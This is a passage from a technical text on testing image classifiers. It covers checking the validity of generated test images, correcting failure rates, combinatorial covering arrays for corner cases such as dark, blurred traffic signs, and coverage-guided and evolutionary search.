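Keeping a generator near its typical output makes its images more likely to be valid. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, this raised the share of valid handwritten digits from 44 per cent (11 of 25) to 80 per cent. But corner-case testers want atypical images, so it is often better to let the generator produce unusual scenes and reject more of them.

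### Automatic measures of realism

Human checking is slow, so several tools use a numerical score instead. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares four tools on fault finding and naturalness. DeepHunter makes many small changes, such as shifts in brightness, and keeps those that activate new parts of the network. DeepFault looks for neurons linked to wrong answers and alters the image to activate them. AdvGAN trains a generator to add misleading changes, and SINVAD searches through latent vectors.

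The researchers started from 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. One dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of photographs 32 pixels wide. They measured fault finding by the share of originals that led to at least one misclassified version. They measured naturalness with LPIPS, which compares an altered image with its original using the internal features of a neural network. Lower scores mean the two look more alike.

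| Tool | Handwritten digits: faults, LPIPS | CIFAR-10: faults, LPIPS | ImageNet: faults, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4%, 0.45 | 72.0%, 0.23 | 34.0%, 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.17 | 90.0%, 0.61 | 42.6%, 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 0.12 | 83.8%, 0.29 | 32.0%, 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89.0%, 0.29 | 52.3%, 0.56 | 100.0%, 0.94 |

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is useless for judging the classifier because SINVAD's generator couldn't handle the larger photographs and produced invalid images, some of them simply black. Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools that find more faults tend to make less natural images. The ImageNet results largely fit this conclusion, but on handwritten digits AdvGAN found the most faults and also had the best naturalness score.

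Nobody rated these images, and LPIPS is a poor substitute for human ratings in a corner-case test. It measures an image's distance from the original, so a very dark image of a sign may score badly even if everyone can read the sign. Changing a few pixels may also turn a 3 into an 8 with little effect on the score.

Other measures compare an image with the training data. SelfOracle, one of two automatic validators that Riccio and Tonella compared with human judgments, trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so SelfOracle rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The other validator, DAIV, works similarly but also uses a second dataset of unrelated images to set its threshold.

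Across all the tasks, the validators matched people's judgement of validity 78 per cent of the time. They rejected some valid images and accepted some invalid ones. People found 75 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits valid, but SelfOracle rejected 60 of them and DAIV 65, mainly because the background was no longer pure black. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, including six that people rejected. They had learned such varied textures that they could reconstruct even a meaningless patchwork.

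Wrongly rejecting valid images is the bigger problem for corner cases. An image of a sign beside an ice road is in the test because such scenes are rare in the training data, and a validator that rejects unfamiliar images may discard it for the same reason. Neither validator checks whether the label is still correct.

Scores for whole sets of images could help a tester choose generator settings, but they can't show whether a particular sign is legible. Weißl and colleagues varied the settings of their own tool and found that FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, closely followed people's ratings of realism (a rank correlation of 0.82). Arif and colleagues used a related measure, KID, and found that two pictures could have the same score even though people could identify only one of them.

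Ghobari and colleagues got better results by combining 13 measures with human judgement. A small classifier predicts from the 13 scores whether an image is valid. If its confidence is too low, the image stays in a pool from which people label a random batch, and the classifier then learns from their labels. On the power-line images, this reached 96 per cent accuracy when people labelled 19.5 per cent of the set, and 99 per cent when they labelled 43 per cent. To reach the same accuracies on the small photographs, people had to label 48.8 and 82.1 per cent. The researchers simulated the human answers from existing labels, so the figures don't account for labelling mistakes.

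Even a validity check with 96 per cent accuracy gives 16 wrong verdicts in a set of 400 images. If the classifier under test misreads 60 of the 400 and most of the wrong verdicts concern those 60, correcting them could change the failure rate a lot. People should therefore check all the failures themselves.

### A second model as a screen

A tester could also use another classifier, or a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, to identify the sign in an image. This takes little effort and can catch a wrong digit that a realism score would miss. However, the second model may share the weaknesses of the classifier being tested, especially if both were trained on similar photographs.

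Suppose the tested classifier misclassifies 20 of 100 valid images, and the screen also misclassifies 20 and rejects them as wrongly labelled. If the two models' errors are independent, the screen rejects 4 of the 20 failures and 16 of the 80 correctly classified images, so the failure rate among the remaining 80 is still 20 per cent. If 15 of the screen's errors fall on images that the classifier also misclassifies, the screen removes 15 of the failures the test was meant to find, leaving 5 among 80 images, a rate of about 6 per cent.

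Using the tested classifier to screen its own test images is even riskier. Weißl and colleagues kept an initial ImageNet picture only if the tested classifier recognised the intended class. That suits their search, which starts from a correct classification and tries to change it. In a corner-case test, the same rule would remove every scene that the classifier misclassifies even in good light.

Screening images with several classifiers helps only partly. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that three classifiers with different designs gave the same generated CIFAR-10 images scores of 96.5 to 97.2 per cent, and three others gave a set of ImageNet images scores of 71.8 to 75.8 per cent. Such agreement makes it less likely that a result depends on one network's design, but the classifiers could still share a blind spot.

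The tester should compare any automatic screen with human judgements before relying on it. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) gives a good example, although its screens judged whether images were safe, not whether their labels were right. Two people labelled 400 generated images and settled their disagreements, and the researchers then compared three screens with the agreed labels. The screens matched 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 per cent of the labels. For traffic signs, the comparison should include corner-case images, because a screen that works in daylight may fail in the dark. A screen is safest when it is used only to choose which images people look at first, and never to reject an image by itself.

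### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose a tester makes 400 images for one corner, such as dark, low-contrast, blurred signs in flood water, and the classifier misreads 60. The raw failure rate is 15 per cent. Reviewers then find that 25 of the 60 are invalid, which leaves 35 genuine failures.

It is tempting to report 35/400, or 8.8 per cent, but the 400 still include the 25 invalid images. Removing them gives 35/375, or 9.3 per cent. That is still too low if some of the 340 correctly classified images are invalid too. The generator may have left out the water, or the classifier may have guessed an illegible sign correctly. If q is the share of the 340 that are valid, the failure rate among valid images is

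35 / (35 + 340q)

Reviewing a random sample of the 340 correct images is enough to estimate q. If 10 of 100 sampled images are invalid, q is 0.9, about 306 of the 340 are valid, and the failure rate is 35/341, or 10.3 per cent.

| Invalid share of the 340 correct images | Estimated valid images in total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 375 | 9.3% |
| 10% | 341 | 10.3% |
| 25% | 290 | 12.1% |
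| 42% | 233 | 15.0% |

In the last row, invalid images are as common among the correct answers as among the failures (25 of 60 is 42 per cent), so the corrected rate equals the raw one. Invalid images distort the raw rate only when their share differs between the two groups. They are usually more common among failures, because a classifier's answer to a wrongly drawn or illegible sign is likely to be marked wrong.

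Finding 10 invalid images in the sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 5.5 to 17.4 per cent, which puts the failure rate between 9.8 and 11.1 per cent. That uncertainty is small enough to justify reviewing 160 images instead of 400. The reviewers should see the 60 failures and the 100 correct images in one shuffled set, because anyone who knows which images failed may be quicker to call them invalid.

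### Images that nobody can read

Testers who discard illegible images may miss the worst conditions the system will encounter. In an example from Ghobari and colleagues, added snow whites out the scene so thoroughly that even experts could not find a defect. They count the image as invalid, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy. But white-outs happen in Canada, whose weather the images were meant to imitate, and a power company would want to know whether its system reports "no defect" during one.

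The best reply is that the classifier should abstain in such conditions, returning "no reading" instead of a class. Ordinary programs often do this by checking their input first. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a square-root function that raises an error for a negative number, whereas an animal classifier given a picture of a car still returns an animal. A classifier therefore needs an extra rule to abstain, such as rejecting any answer with a score below 0.9.

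This justifies removing illegible images from the failure rate, but not from the test. If the generator drew the wrong digit or an impossible scene, the image can be discarded. If the sign is drawn correctly but is illegible because of darkness and blur that the ODD allows, the image belongs in a separate set with "no reading" as the expected answer. Suppose 15 of the 25 invalid failures are of this kind, and the classifier gives a wrong class with a score above 0.9 on 11 of them. Those 11 errors are a serious finding, even though they don't count towards the 10.3 per cent.

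A classifier that always abstained would get a perfect result on this set, so the tester also has to report how often it abstains on legible signs. The tester pasted in the signs and knows what they were, and should count correct answers separately, because the best networks beat people under heavy noise in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. If a classifier reads illegible signs correctly far more often than chance, it is using information that people can't see, and the tester shouldn't penalise it for not abstaining.

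When most of the images in a corner are illegible, the failure rate describes only the easier minority, so the auditor should report the illegible share beside it. A large illegible share also means the ODD allows conditions in which this kind of camera can't be expected to read signs. The developer then has to narrow the ODD or give the vehicle another source for the speed limit, such as a map.

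## Choosing combinations before the classifier is run

The most thorough plan is to test every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design. The traffic-sign classifier has 162 combinations, so at 400 images each the tester needs 64,800 images. These come from 2,400 base pictures (400 for each scene), and a classifier that reads 100 images a second can process them in about 11 minutes. Human checking takes much longer. Five people spending five seconds each on every image would need 450 hours in total, so a tester would probably review the failures and only a sample of the correct answers.

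A full factorial design includes every corner case and every single-factor control, so the tester can work out every interaction. It is the best choice when feasible, but the number of combinations rises steeply with the number of factors. Adding three features with three levels each, such as noise, glare and tilt, would raise the combinations from 162 to 4,374 and the images to about 1.75 million. Ten such features and six scenes would give 354,294 combinations.

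Running only the 40 combinations that have an unlikely scene and an extreme value for every feature reduces the test to 16,000 images. But the number of combinations still doubles with each added feature, so ten features have 1,024 corners, which makes 5,120 combinations in five scenes. A corners-only plan also has no controls, so a failure on a dark, blurred picture of a flood could be due to the flood alone.

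### Covering arrays

Software testers use far fewer combinations by requiring only that every combination of values for any few factors appears somewhere in the plan. For example, the plan must include a dark image of a sign on a lorry and a blurred image with low contrast, but one dark, blurred, low-contrast image of a sign on a lorry meets both requirements.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a set of tests D as

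CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Uᵗ is the set of all permitted value combinations of any t factors, and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in D. For t = 2, the traffic-sign classifier has 81 value pairs, of which 27 combine two feature levels and 54 combine a scene with a feature level. For t = 3, it has 189 triples. Each test contains six pairs and four triples.

A covering array of strength t is a table with one column per factor and one row per test. Its t-way coverage is 1, which means that for every set of t columns, each permitted combination of values appears in at least one row. If all combinations of values appear equally often in every such set, the table is also an orthogonal array.

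*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, shows how much this saves. They described pictures of a person crossing at a junction by ten dimensions, such as time of day, rain, street condition and pose. One rule removes the impossible combinations and leaves 9,216. They used PICT, an open-source program from Microsoft, to produce the arrays.

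| Strength t | Value combinations to cover | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 10 (everything) | 9,216 | 9,216 |

Random tests do almost as well at first. In the same study, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three, but around 100 were needed to cover nearly all the pairs reliably. The main benefit of an array is therefore that it guarantees coverage of the last few pairs. This is useful to an auditor because rare combinations matter, but the guarantee applies only to pairs.

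### Do a few factors cause most failures?

Testers use covering arrays on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few factors. If a program fails whenever two particular settings occur together, every pairwise array contains a test that triggers the failure.

There is good evidence that many errors in ordinary software depend on only a few inputs. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors came from one input or from two together. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, cite the same research for the claim that interactions of two, three or four components explain most software faults. This is plausible because the conditions programmers write, such as "if it is night and raining", seldom involve six variables at once.

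A neural network has no such conditions. It adds up evidence from the whole picture, so a third or fourth factor can tip an answer that two factors only weakened. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, nevertheless put forward the hypothesis that a few factors are enough for networks too. They tested three networks that predict a steering angle from road images:

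1. They took 19 road images and seven kinds of change, including blur, brightness and contrast, with ten values each.
2. They applied each change by itself and kept a value only if it moved all three predictions by at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is 2.5 degrees of steering.
3. They combined the remaining values in pairwise arrays, with at most 126 rows per image.
4. They counted the rows on which a network's steering angle moved too far from its answer on the original image.

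For one image with 121 rows, one network produced an inconsistent angle on 29 rows and another on 95. The third network was steadier and stayed within 0.1 on every row for eight of the 19 images.

Every change was harmless by itself, so these failures came from combinations. However, each row sets all the transformations in the array at once, so we can't tell from a failing row how many of them were needed. The transformations may not even have interacted, since seven changes that each move the angle by 0.09 would move it by 0.63 if their effects simply added up. The experiment also increased brightness and contrast but never reduced them.

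The minivan experiment is evidence against the few-factors assumption. Metzen and colleagues used an array that covered triples, and they needed combinations of at least three dimensions to explain most of the variation in the snowplow score. An auditor should therefore treat the assumption as unproven for classifiers, and as least safe at the corners, where every factor makes the image harder to classify.

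One test per row is also too few for a classifier, so each row in the running example stands for 400 images.

### Pairs and triples for the traffic signs

Six scenes and three levels of brightness make 18 pairs, and each row contains only one of them, so a pairwise array for the running example needs at least 18 rows. The array below has exactly 18. Each group of letters gives brightness, contrast and sharpness in that order, as low (L), nominal (N) or high (H).

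| Scene | Three rows for this scene | Row with every feature extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roadside | LLN, NNH, HHL | HHL |
| Back of a lorry | LLH, NNL, HHN | LLH |
| Flood water | LNL, NHN, HLH | HLH |
| Fallen on the verge | LHL, NLN, HNH | LHL |
| Mural of discs | LNN, NHH, HLL | HLL |
| Ice road | LHH, NLL, HNN | LHH |

Every scene appears once with each level of each feature, and every pair of feature levels appears exactly twice, so the array is orthogonal.

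Only six of the 18 rows have all three features extreme, and no 18-row orthogonal array can have more. The proof is a count of the rows that contain a nominal level:

- Each feature is nominal in 6 rows.
- Any two features are nominal together in 2 rows.
- Let m be the number of rows in which all three are nominal.

Inclusion-exclusion gives 6 + 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 + m = 12 + m rows with at least one nominal feature. That leaves 6 − m rows with none, so at most six.

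One of the six rows in the table uses the ordinary scene, so the array contains five of the 40 corner cases that combine three extreme features with an unlikely scene. It leaves out the LLL corner, so a tester could report full pairwise coverage without testing any dark, low-contrast, blurred images.

The array has too few rows to include many corners, but it isn't biased against them. Eighteen combinations drawn at random would include about 5.3 with all three features extreme, so the array does as well as chance. Giving up the balance helps only slightly, since an 18-row covering array that isn't orthogonal can have at most nine such rows.

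A triple array needs at least 54 rows, because six scenes and two features with three levels each make 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 triples. Such an array can be built by numbering each feature's levels 0, 1 and 2 and giving each scene the nine rows whose sum leaves a chosen remainder when divided by 3. Two scenes get remainder 0, two get remainder 1 and two get remainder 2. The same counting argument, applied to one scene's nine rows, gives 9 − 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 − m = 3 − m rows with every feature extreme, where m is the number of rows with every feature at its middle level. The five unlikely scenes therefore contribute at most 15 of the 40 corner cases, and the array has three times as many rows as the pairwise array.

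### Putting the corners back

The simplest remedy is to require the plan to include the corner cases. PICT and similar programs accept required tests as seed rows and add only the rows needed to complete the coverage. With the 40 corner cases as seeds, ten more rows are enough to cover every pair.

Adding twelve rows would be better, one for the ordinary image with every factor nominal and 11 for the edge cases. The resulting 52 rows also cover all 81 pairs, and they include each extreme or rare condition by itself for comparison. At 400 images per row, this requires 20,800 images, about a third as many as the full factorial design.

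Seeds also help when a tester adds a factor partway through. Gladisch and colleagues had 420 rows for a 15-dimensional model of roads and lanes, and then added road friction with four values. They set friction to normal in the old rows, kept those rows as seeds, and needed only 63 new ones. An auditor who adds sensor noise after the first round could reuse the earlier images in the same way.

The tester can also use mixed strength, requiring all triples of features but only pairs of a scene and a feature. This takes 27 rows and includes every corner of the feature box, but each corner appears in only one scene.

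A tester who needs only corner cases can remove the nominal levels and the ordinary scene before building the array, so that every row is one of the 40 corner cases. Ten rows then cover all pairs of the remaining values, and 20 cover all triples. This scales well to ten features, where running every corner case would be impractical, but the tester has to add rows for the controls.

| Plan | Rows | Images at 400 per row | Included out of the 40 corner cases |
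|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise array shown above | 18 | 7,200 | 5 |
| Extreme levels and unlikely scenes only, all triples | 20 | 8,000 | 20 |
| Mixed strength | 27 | 10,800 | Up to 8 |
| All 40 corner cases, the nominal case and the edge cases | 52 | 20,800 | 40 |
| Triple array | 54 | 21,600 | Up to 15 |
| Every combination | 162 | 64,800 | 40 |

For the traffic-sign classifier, the 52-row plan is the best choice if the full design is impractical. Its main gap is that it leaves out all 110 combinations with two or three extreme or rare factors, so when a four-factor corner fails, the tester can't tell whether two of the factors would have been enough to cause the failure.

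Testers must exclude impossible combinations before the program builds the array. Suppose no image can be both very bright and very high in contrast. Two rows of the 18-row array, HHL in the ordinary scene and HHN on the lorry, are then useless. Deleting them afterwards would leave six pairs of a scene and a feature level uncovered, including the ordinary scene with high brightness. If the program is given the rule from the start, it covers those pairs with rows that are possible. The rule also reduces the number of corner cases from 40 to 30, and the report should give the smaller number.

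### Combinations missing from the training data

Covering arrays treat all combinations alike, but some appear thousands of times in a classifier's training data. An auditor with access to that data can measure which combinations it covers and test the missing ones first. Gladisch and colleagues measured coverage for Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, by recording which of 34 object and region labels appeared in each picture. Any two labels can be present or absent in four combinations. Across all pairs of labels, the training pictures contained 89.8 per cent of these combinations and the validation pictures 82.9 per cent. Some gaps were trivial, because a few labels had the same value in every picture, but the validation set also had no tunnels.

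Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) turned this into a comparison between two datasets. If T is the test data and S the training data, the combinatorial coverage difference is

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

This is the share of the t-way value combinations in T that never occur in S. It is 0 if the training data contains them all and 1 if it contains none. Suppose the training data for the sign classifier includes every combination of feature levels, but only in the ordinary scene. It then contains 36 of the 81 pairs, so the difference is 45/81, or 0.56.

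To rank the 162 combinations, the auditor counts how many of each one's six pairs are missing from the training data and tests those with the most missing pairs first. If the training data includes lorries in every condition except darkness, the nine dark lorry combinations come ahead of the other lorry combinations. The ranking fails if none of the five unlikely scenes occurs in training, because all 135 combinations with an unlikely scene then lack exactly three pairs and tie for first place. Counting how often each pair occurs can't break that tie, but it helps when the scenes are rare rather than absent. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, list such frequency measures among their latest research.

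Cody and colleagues tested whether missing combinations predict errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 rotated digits at each of six angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its class has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region in an autoencoder's latent space. An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values never occurred in the upright images.

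| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

The network did much worse on the uncovered images than on the covered ones at every rotation angle, which supports testing missing combinations first. It also did badly on covered images when the rotation was large, so coverage does not show that the network is safe.

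The link is weaker for whole datasets. As rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, but the share of test pairs missing from the training data stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 with no clear trend. Only the share of training pairs missing from the test data rose steadily, from 0.04 to 0.28. Even that trend disappeared without the autoencoder factor, because rotation hardly changes the loop or the amount of ink, so an auditor who left that factor out would see no sign of the fall in accuracy.

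Cody and Freeman used metric learning, which transforms the data so that items of different classes lie further apart, to try to make the measure less dependent on the choice of factors. They divided the transformed values into levels and calculated coverage differences separately for the test items that a classifier got right and those it got wrong. A wider gap between the two meant that coverage predicted errors better. Across six datasets and three strengths, at least one of three metric-learning methods widened the gap in 10 of 18 cases and did at least as well as the original data in 15. In the other three cases, all from a dataset on rice grains, every method did worse than the original data.

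These results offer modest support at best for image testing. All six datasets were tables of measurements or categories, and the comparison used the best of the three methods each time. Cody and Freeman also measured the share of training combinations missing from the test items. A small group of items contains fewer combinations than a large one, so the misclassified items, usually the smaller group, would tend to score higher even if they were a random sample. That could explain part of the gap, and perhaps also why they found a wider gap for more accurate classifiers.

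### Weights and continuous settings

A covering array must include each combination at least once, however important it is. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives every level a weight. Each combination of levels from any k factors must then appear in at least as many images as the product of those levels' weights. With 20 factors of three levels each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs to cover when k = 2.

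In the running example, the tester might give extreme levels a weight of 3, unlikely scenes a weight of 2, and everything else a weight of 1. With k = 2, every dark, low-contrast pair needs nine images, but all nine could have nominal sharpness, so weighted pairs can miss the corners too. With k = 4, each of the 40 corner cases needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 images, and the all-nominal ordinary case needs one. Of the 3,773 images in the plan, 2,160, or 57 per cent, are for corner cases. Weights therefore work well for dividing a fixed budget once the corners are in the plan.

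Three levels per feature also leave the values in between untested. A space-filling design treats brightness, contrast and sharpness as continuous and spreads the tests evenly across their combined ranges. In a Latin hypercube, the most common kind, the tester divides each feature's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses each slice exactly once. With 100 tests, the plan includes 100 different brightness values instead of three, which makes it much easier to see where accuracy starts to fall.

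Even spacing rarely produces corners, though. If "extreme" means the lowest or highest tenth of a range, a test has a 20 per cent chance of being extreme on one feature and a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of being extreme on all three. A Latin hypercube of 100 tests would contain fewer than one corner on average, so a tester who uses this method should add the eight corners by hand.

### Covering a latent space

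The columns of a covering array don't have to be factors that a person has named. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, apply the idea to neurons inside the classifier, which means running it first. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) use the latent vector of a variational autoencoder, so their tool, CIT4DNN, can choose its tests before running the classifier:

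1. It divides each number in the latent vector into intervals of equal probability, usually 20.
2. It builds a covering array with one column for each number in the vector, so that every combination of intervals for any three numbers appears.
3. To get rare images, it adds a constraint on the vector's distance from the centre of the latent space. Most vectors lie at a similar distance, so rare ones are unusually far out or unusually close in.
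4. It picks a vector that fits each row and decodes it into an image.

The array depends on the size of the latent vector, not on the images, so a tester can reuse it for another dataset whose autoencoder has a latent vector of the same size.

Dola and colleagues ran the images through two networks trained on the same data and counted a fault whenever their classifications differed. For handwritten digits, they found 768 faults in 14,658 tests from the central 99 per cent of the latent distribution, or 5 per cent. Among very rare images, which make up about one in 10,000 of the distribution, they found 3,145 faults in 16,073 tests, or 20 per cent. The increase was much smaller for pictures of clothing, from 24 to 27 per cent.

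The digit results suggest that rare combinations of features cause more errors, but some of the increase may come from bad images. A rare latent vector is more likely to decode into an illegible digit, and two networks will often disagree about what it is. Dola and colleagues checked realism only for images from the central 99 per cent. Their fault count also leaves out any image that both networks misread in the same way.

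CIT4DNN doesn't need a list of factors, so it may produce combinations that no tester would think of. But the numbers in a latent vector have no names, so an auditor can't tell from full coverage of them whether the tests included a dark, blurred sign in flood water. CIT4DNN could supplement the 52-row plan for the sign classifier, with people checking the label of every image it produces.

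## Choosing combinations from the classifier's earlier answers

A tester who has already run some combinations can use the results to choose the next ones. If the classifier misreads dark signs on lorries but reads nearly everything else correctly, it makes little sense to spread the remaining tests evenly. Adaptive selection is useful when each result takes a lot of work, such as staging a photograph, rendering a scene or checking a label. The 162 combinations in the running example take only minutes to run, so adaptive selection matters there mainly if the tester adds more factors or has little time for human checking.

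### What "informative" means

Adaptive methods rank untested combinations by how informative a test would be, which can mean at least three things: how likely the test is to fail, how uncertain its result is, or how much it differs from the failures already found.

Uncertainty has a standard unit, the bit. Suppose a combination fails if the classifier misreads more than 10 per cent of its images, and the tester thinks this will happen with probability p. The expected information from the verdict is its entropy:

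H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A test with a failure probability of 0.5 yields 1 bit of information, and one with a probability of 0.02 yields 0.14 bit. A test with a probability of 0.98 also yields 0.14 bit, because the formula treats passes and failures alike.

| Untested combination | Predicted probability of failure | Information | Similar failures already found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, low-contrast, blurred sign in flood water | 0.98 | 0.14 bit | Several |
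| Bright, low-contrast, sharp sign in front of the mural | 0.50 | 1 bit | One |
| Dark, high-contrast, sharp sign beside the ice road | 0.20 | 0.72 bit | None |

A tester looking for failures would run the flood combination next. One who wants to reduce uncertainty would choose the mural, and one looking for a new kind of failure would choose the ice road. The tester would learn little from the flood test because failure is already predicted, but it may still matter most, since a developer will want to see misread images before narrowing the ODD.

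Entropy can also mislead if the tester applies it to single images, because the uncertainty that matters is about the failure rate. If the classifier has misread 200 of 400 images, the next answer is as uncertain as a coin toss and has an entropy of 1 bit, but it can move the estimated failure rate only from 50.0 to 50.1 or 49.9 per cent.

### Neuron coverage

The first adaptive tools for neural networks didn't predict failures at all. They favoured images that activated parts of the network that earlier images had left inactive. A network consists of many small computing units called neurons, and its neuron coverage is

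neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Ten images executed every line of code in the networks it examined, but neuron coverage stayed below 34 per cent.

Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage in DeepTest to find useful combinations of image changes. They counted a neuron as active if its output, scaled within its layer, exceeded 0.2. The search is greedy, which means that it keeps every immediate gain and never reconsiders:

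1. Put the original photographs on a stack and take the top one. Start an empty queue for changes that work well on it.
2. Take one change from the queue, or pick one at random if the queue is empty.
3. Pick a second change at random, and a random strength for each.
4. Apply both changes and run the network on the new image.
5. If the image raises neuron coverage, keep it, put it on the stack and add both changes to the queue.
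6. If it doesn't, count a failed try. After a set number of failed tries, go to the next image on the stack.

Each successful image returns to the stack, and later rounds change it again. One photograph can therefore accumulate four or six changes, so somebody has to check that it is still readable.

The guided search was good at raising coverage, the share of neurons that the test images activate. For one steering network, 100 original photographs activated 46 per cent of the neurons, 7,000 versions with one change each activated 75 per cent, and the guided search reached 88 per cent with 254 images. For another network, the corresponding percentages were 25, 41 and 51. The evidence that coverage reflects behaviour was weaker, because the rank correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for one network but about −0.1 for the other two.

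Ma and colleagues extended the idea with DeepCT, which applies t-way coverage to neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and four tests produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111, where 1 means active. Each of the six pairs of neurons has four possible states. The tests produce all four states for four of the pairs, but only two states for each of the other pairs, because neurons 1 and 3 always match, as do 2 and 4. The tests therefore cover 20 of the 24 states (83 per cent), but only four of the six pairs completely (67 per cent).

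Two digit classifiers misclassified about 10 per cent of DeepCT's test images and none of the randomly altered ones. Ma and colleagues had first removed every digit on which random changes had caused an error, which guaranteed random testing a score of zero, so the comparison is weak evidence of DeepCT's advantage.

DeepCT also looked for the smallest pixel change that would produce each activation pattern, so its success may have come from that search. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this argument about coverage tools in general. Its preliminary experiments suggest that these tools find faults because they search for adversarial images, which have small changes designed to cause errors, rather than because their coverage is high. Consistent with this, studies cited in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*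 (2021) found that coverage rose with the number of misclassified images when the test set contained adversarial images, but found no significant correlation in natural test sets.

Raising neuron coverage can even make a test suite worse. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that test suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and skewed the classifier's answers towards certain classes. In an experiment described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), researchers retrained networks on images from the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter. This raised coverage but did not improve the networks' quality. DeepHunter was also less effective than projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image in the direction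 that most increases the classifier's loss.

Researchers still study neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and still lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Neuron coverage has two further drawbacks for an auditor. It requires access to the inside of the network, and it doesn't correspond to any lighting or scene.

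### Evolutionary search and feature maps

Evolutionary search needs only the classifier's scores. The tester starts with a population of images, makes small random changes, keeps the versions that bring the classifier closest to an error, and repeats the process. If the tester always keeps only those versions, however, the whole population may soon descend from a single image.

A feature map prevents this by making images compete only with others of the same kind. The algorithm for this, MAP-Elites, comes from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to classifiers of handwritten digits. Its map is a grid whose axes are measurable features, such as how bold a digit is and how often the pen leaves the paper.

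1. DeepHyperion converts digits from a standard dataset into curves, as DeepJanus does, and chooses a varied starting population.
2. It measures each image's features and converts them into grid coordinates, which place the image in a cell.
3. It calculates the same margin as DeepJanus, which is negative if the classifier is wrong. Each cell keeps the image with the lowest margin.
4. It picks a filled cell at random, regardless of the margin, and slightly reshapes the curves of its digit.
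5. It measures the new image and stores it if its cell is empty or holds an image with a higher margin.
6. It returns to step 4 until the budget runs out.

The 162 combinations of the traffic-sign example already form such a map. Suppose the cell for dark signs on a lorry, with nominal contrast and sharpness, holds an image with a margin of 0.30. The program blurs this image more strongly, which gives a margin of 0.12, and stores the result in the empty cell for dark, blurred signs on a lorry. In a later round, the program shifts the sign slightly on the lorry and the margin falls to −0.05. The new image is misclassified and replaces the old one.

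When the search ends, the map contains the worst image found for each combination. If that image is valid, a negative margin proves that at least one image of that kind causes an error, but it doesn't measure how often such images do. MAP-Elites preserves variety only along the axes the tester chose and can't add new kinds of cell during the search, so a tester who left out the ice road would never get a cell for it.

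The measurements on the axes need checking too. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared their measurements with human judgements of the same features. The correlation was 0.90 for breaks in the line and 0.67 for boldness. For smoothness it was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. A map with that smoothness measure as an axis would have spread the tests across differences that people don't see.

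### Searching a latent space

Another approach is to search the latent vector of an image generator. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) trained a generator on handwritten digits, half of them clean and half both blurred and noisy. For each number in the vector, they calculated how strongly a small change would lower the score of the correct class. They then averaged this over many images and ranked the numbers by influence.

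The researchers then started from an average digit of each class and changed one influential number until the correct class's score fell to 0.50. Of the ten most influential numbers in one example, three mainly added noise, three distorted the shape, three hid part of the digit and one made it fainter. Nobody had programmed the distortions or the hidden parts as separate operations, which is the main advantage over a fixed list of changes.

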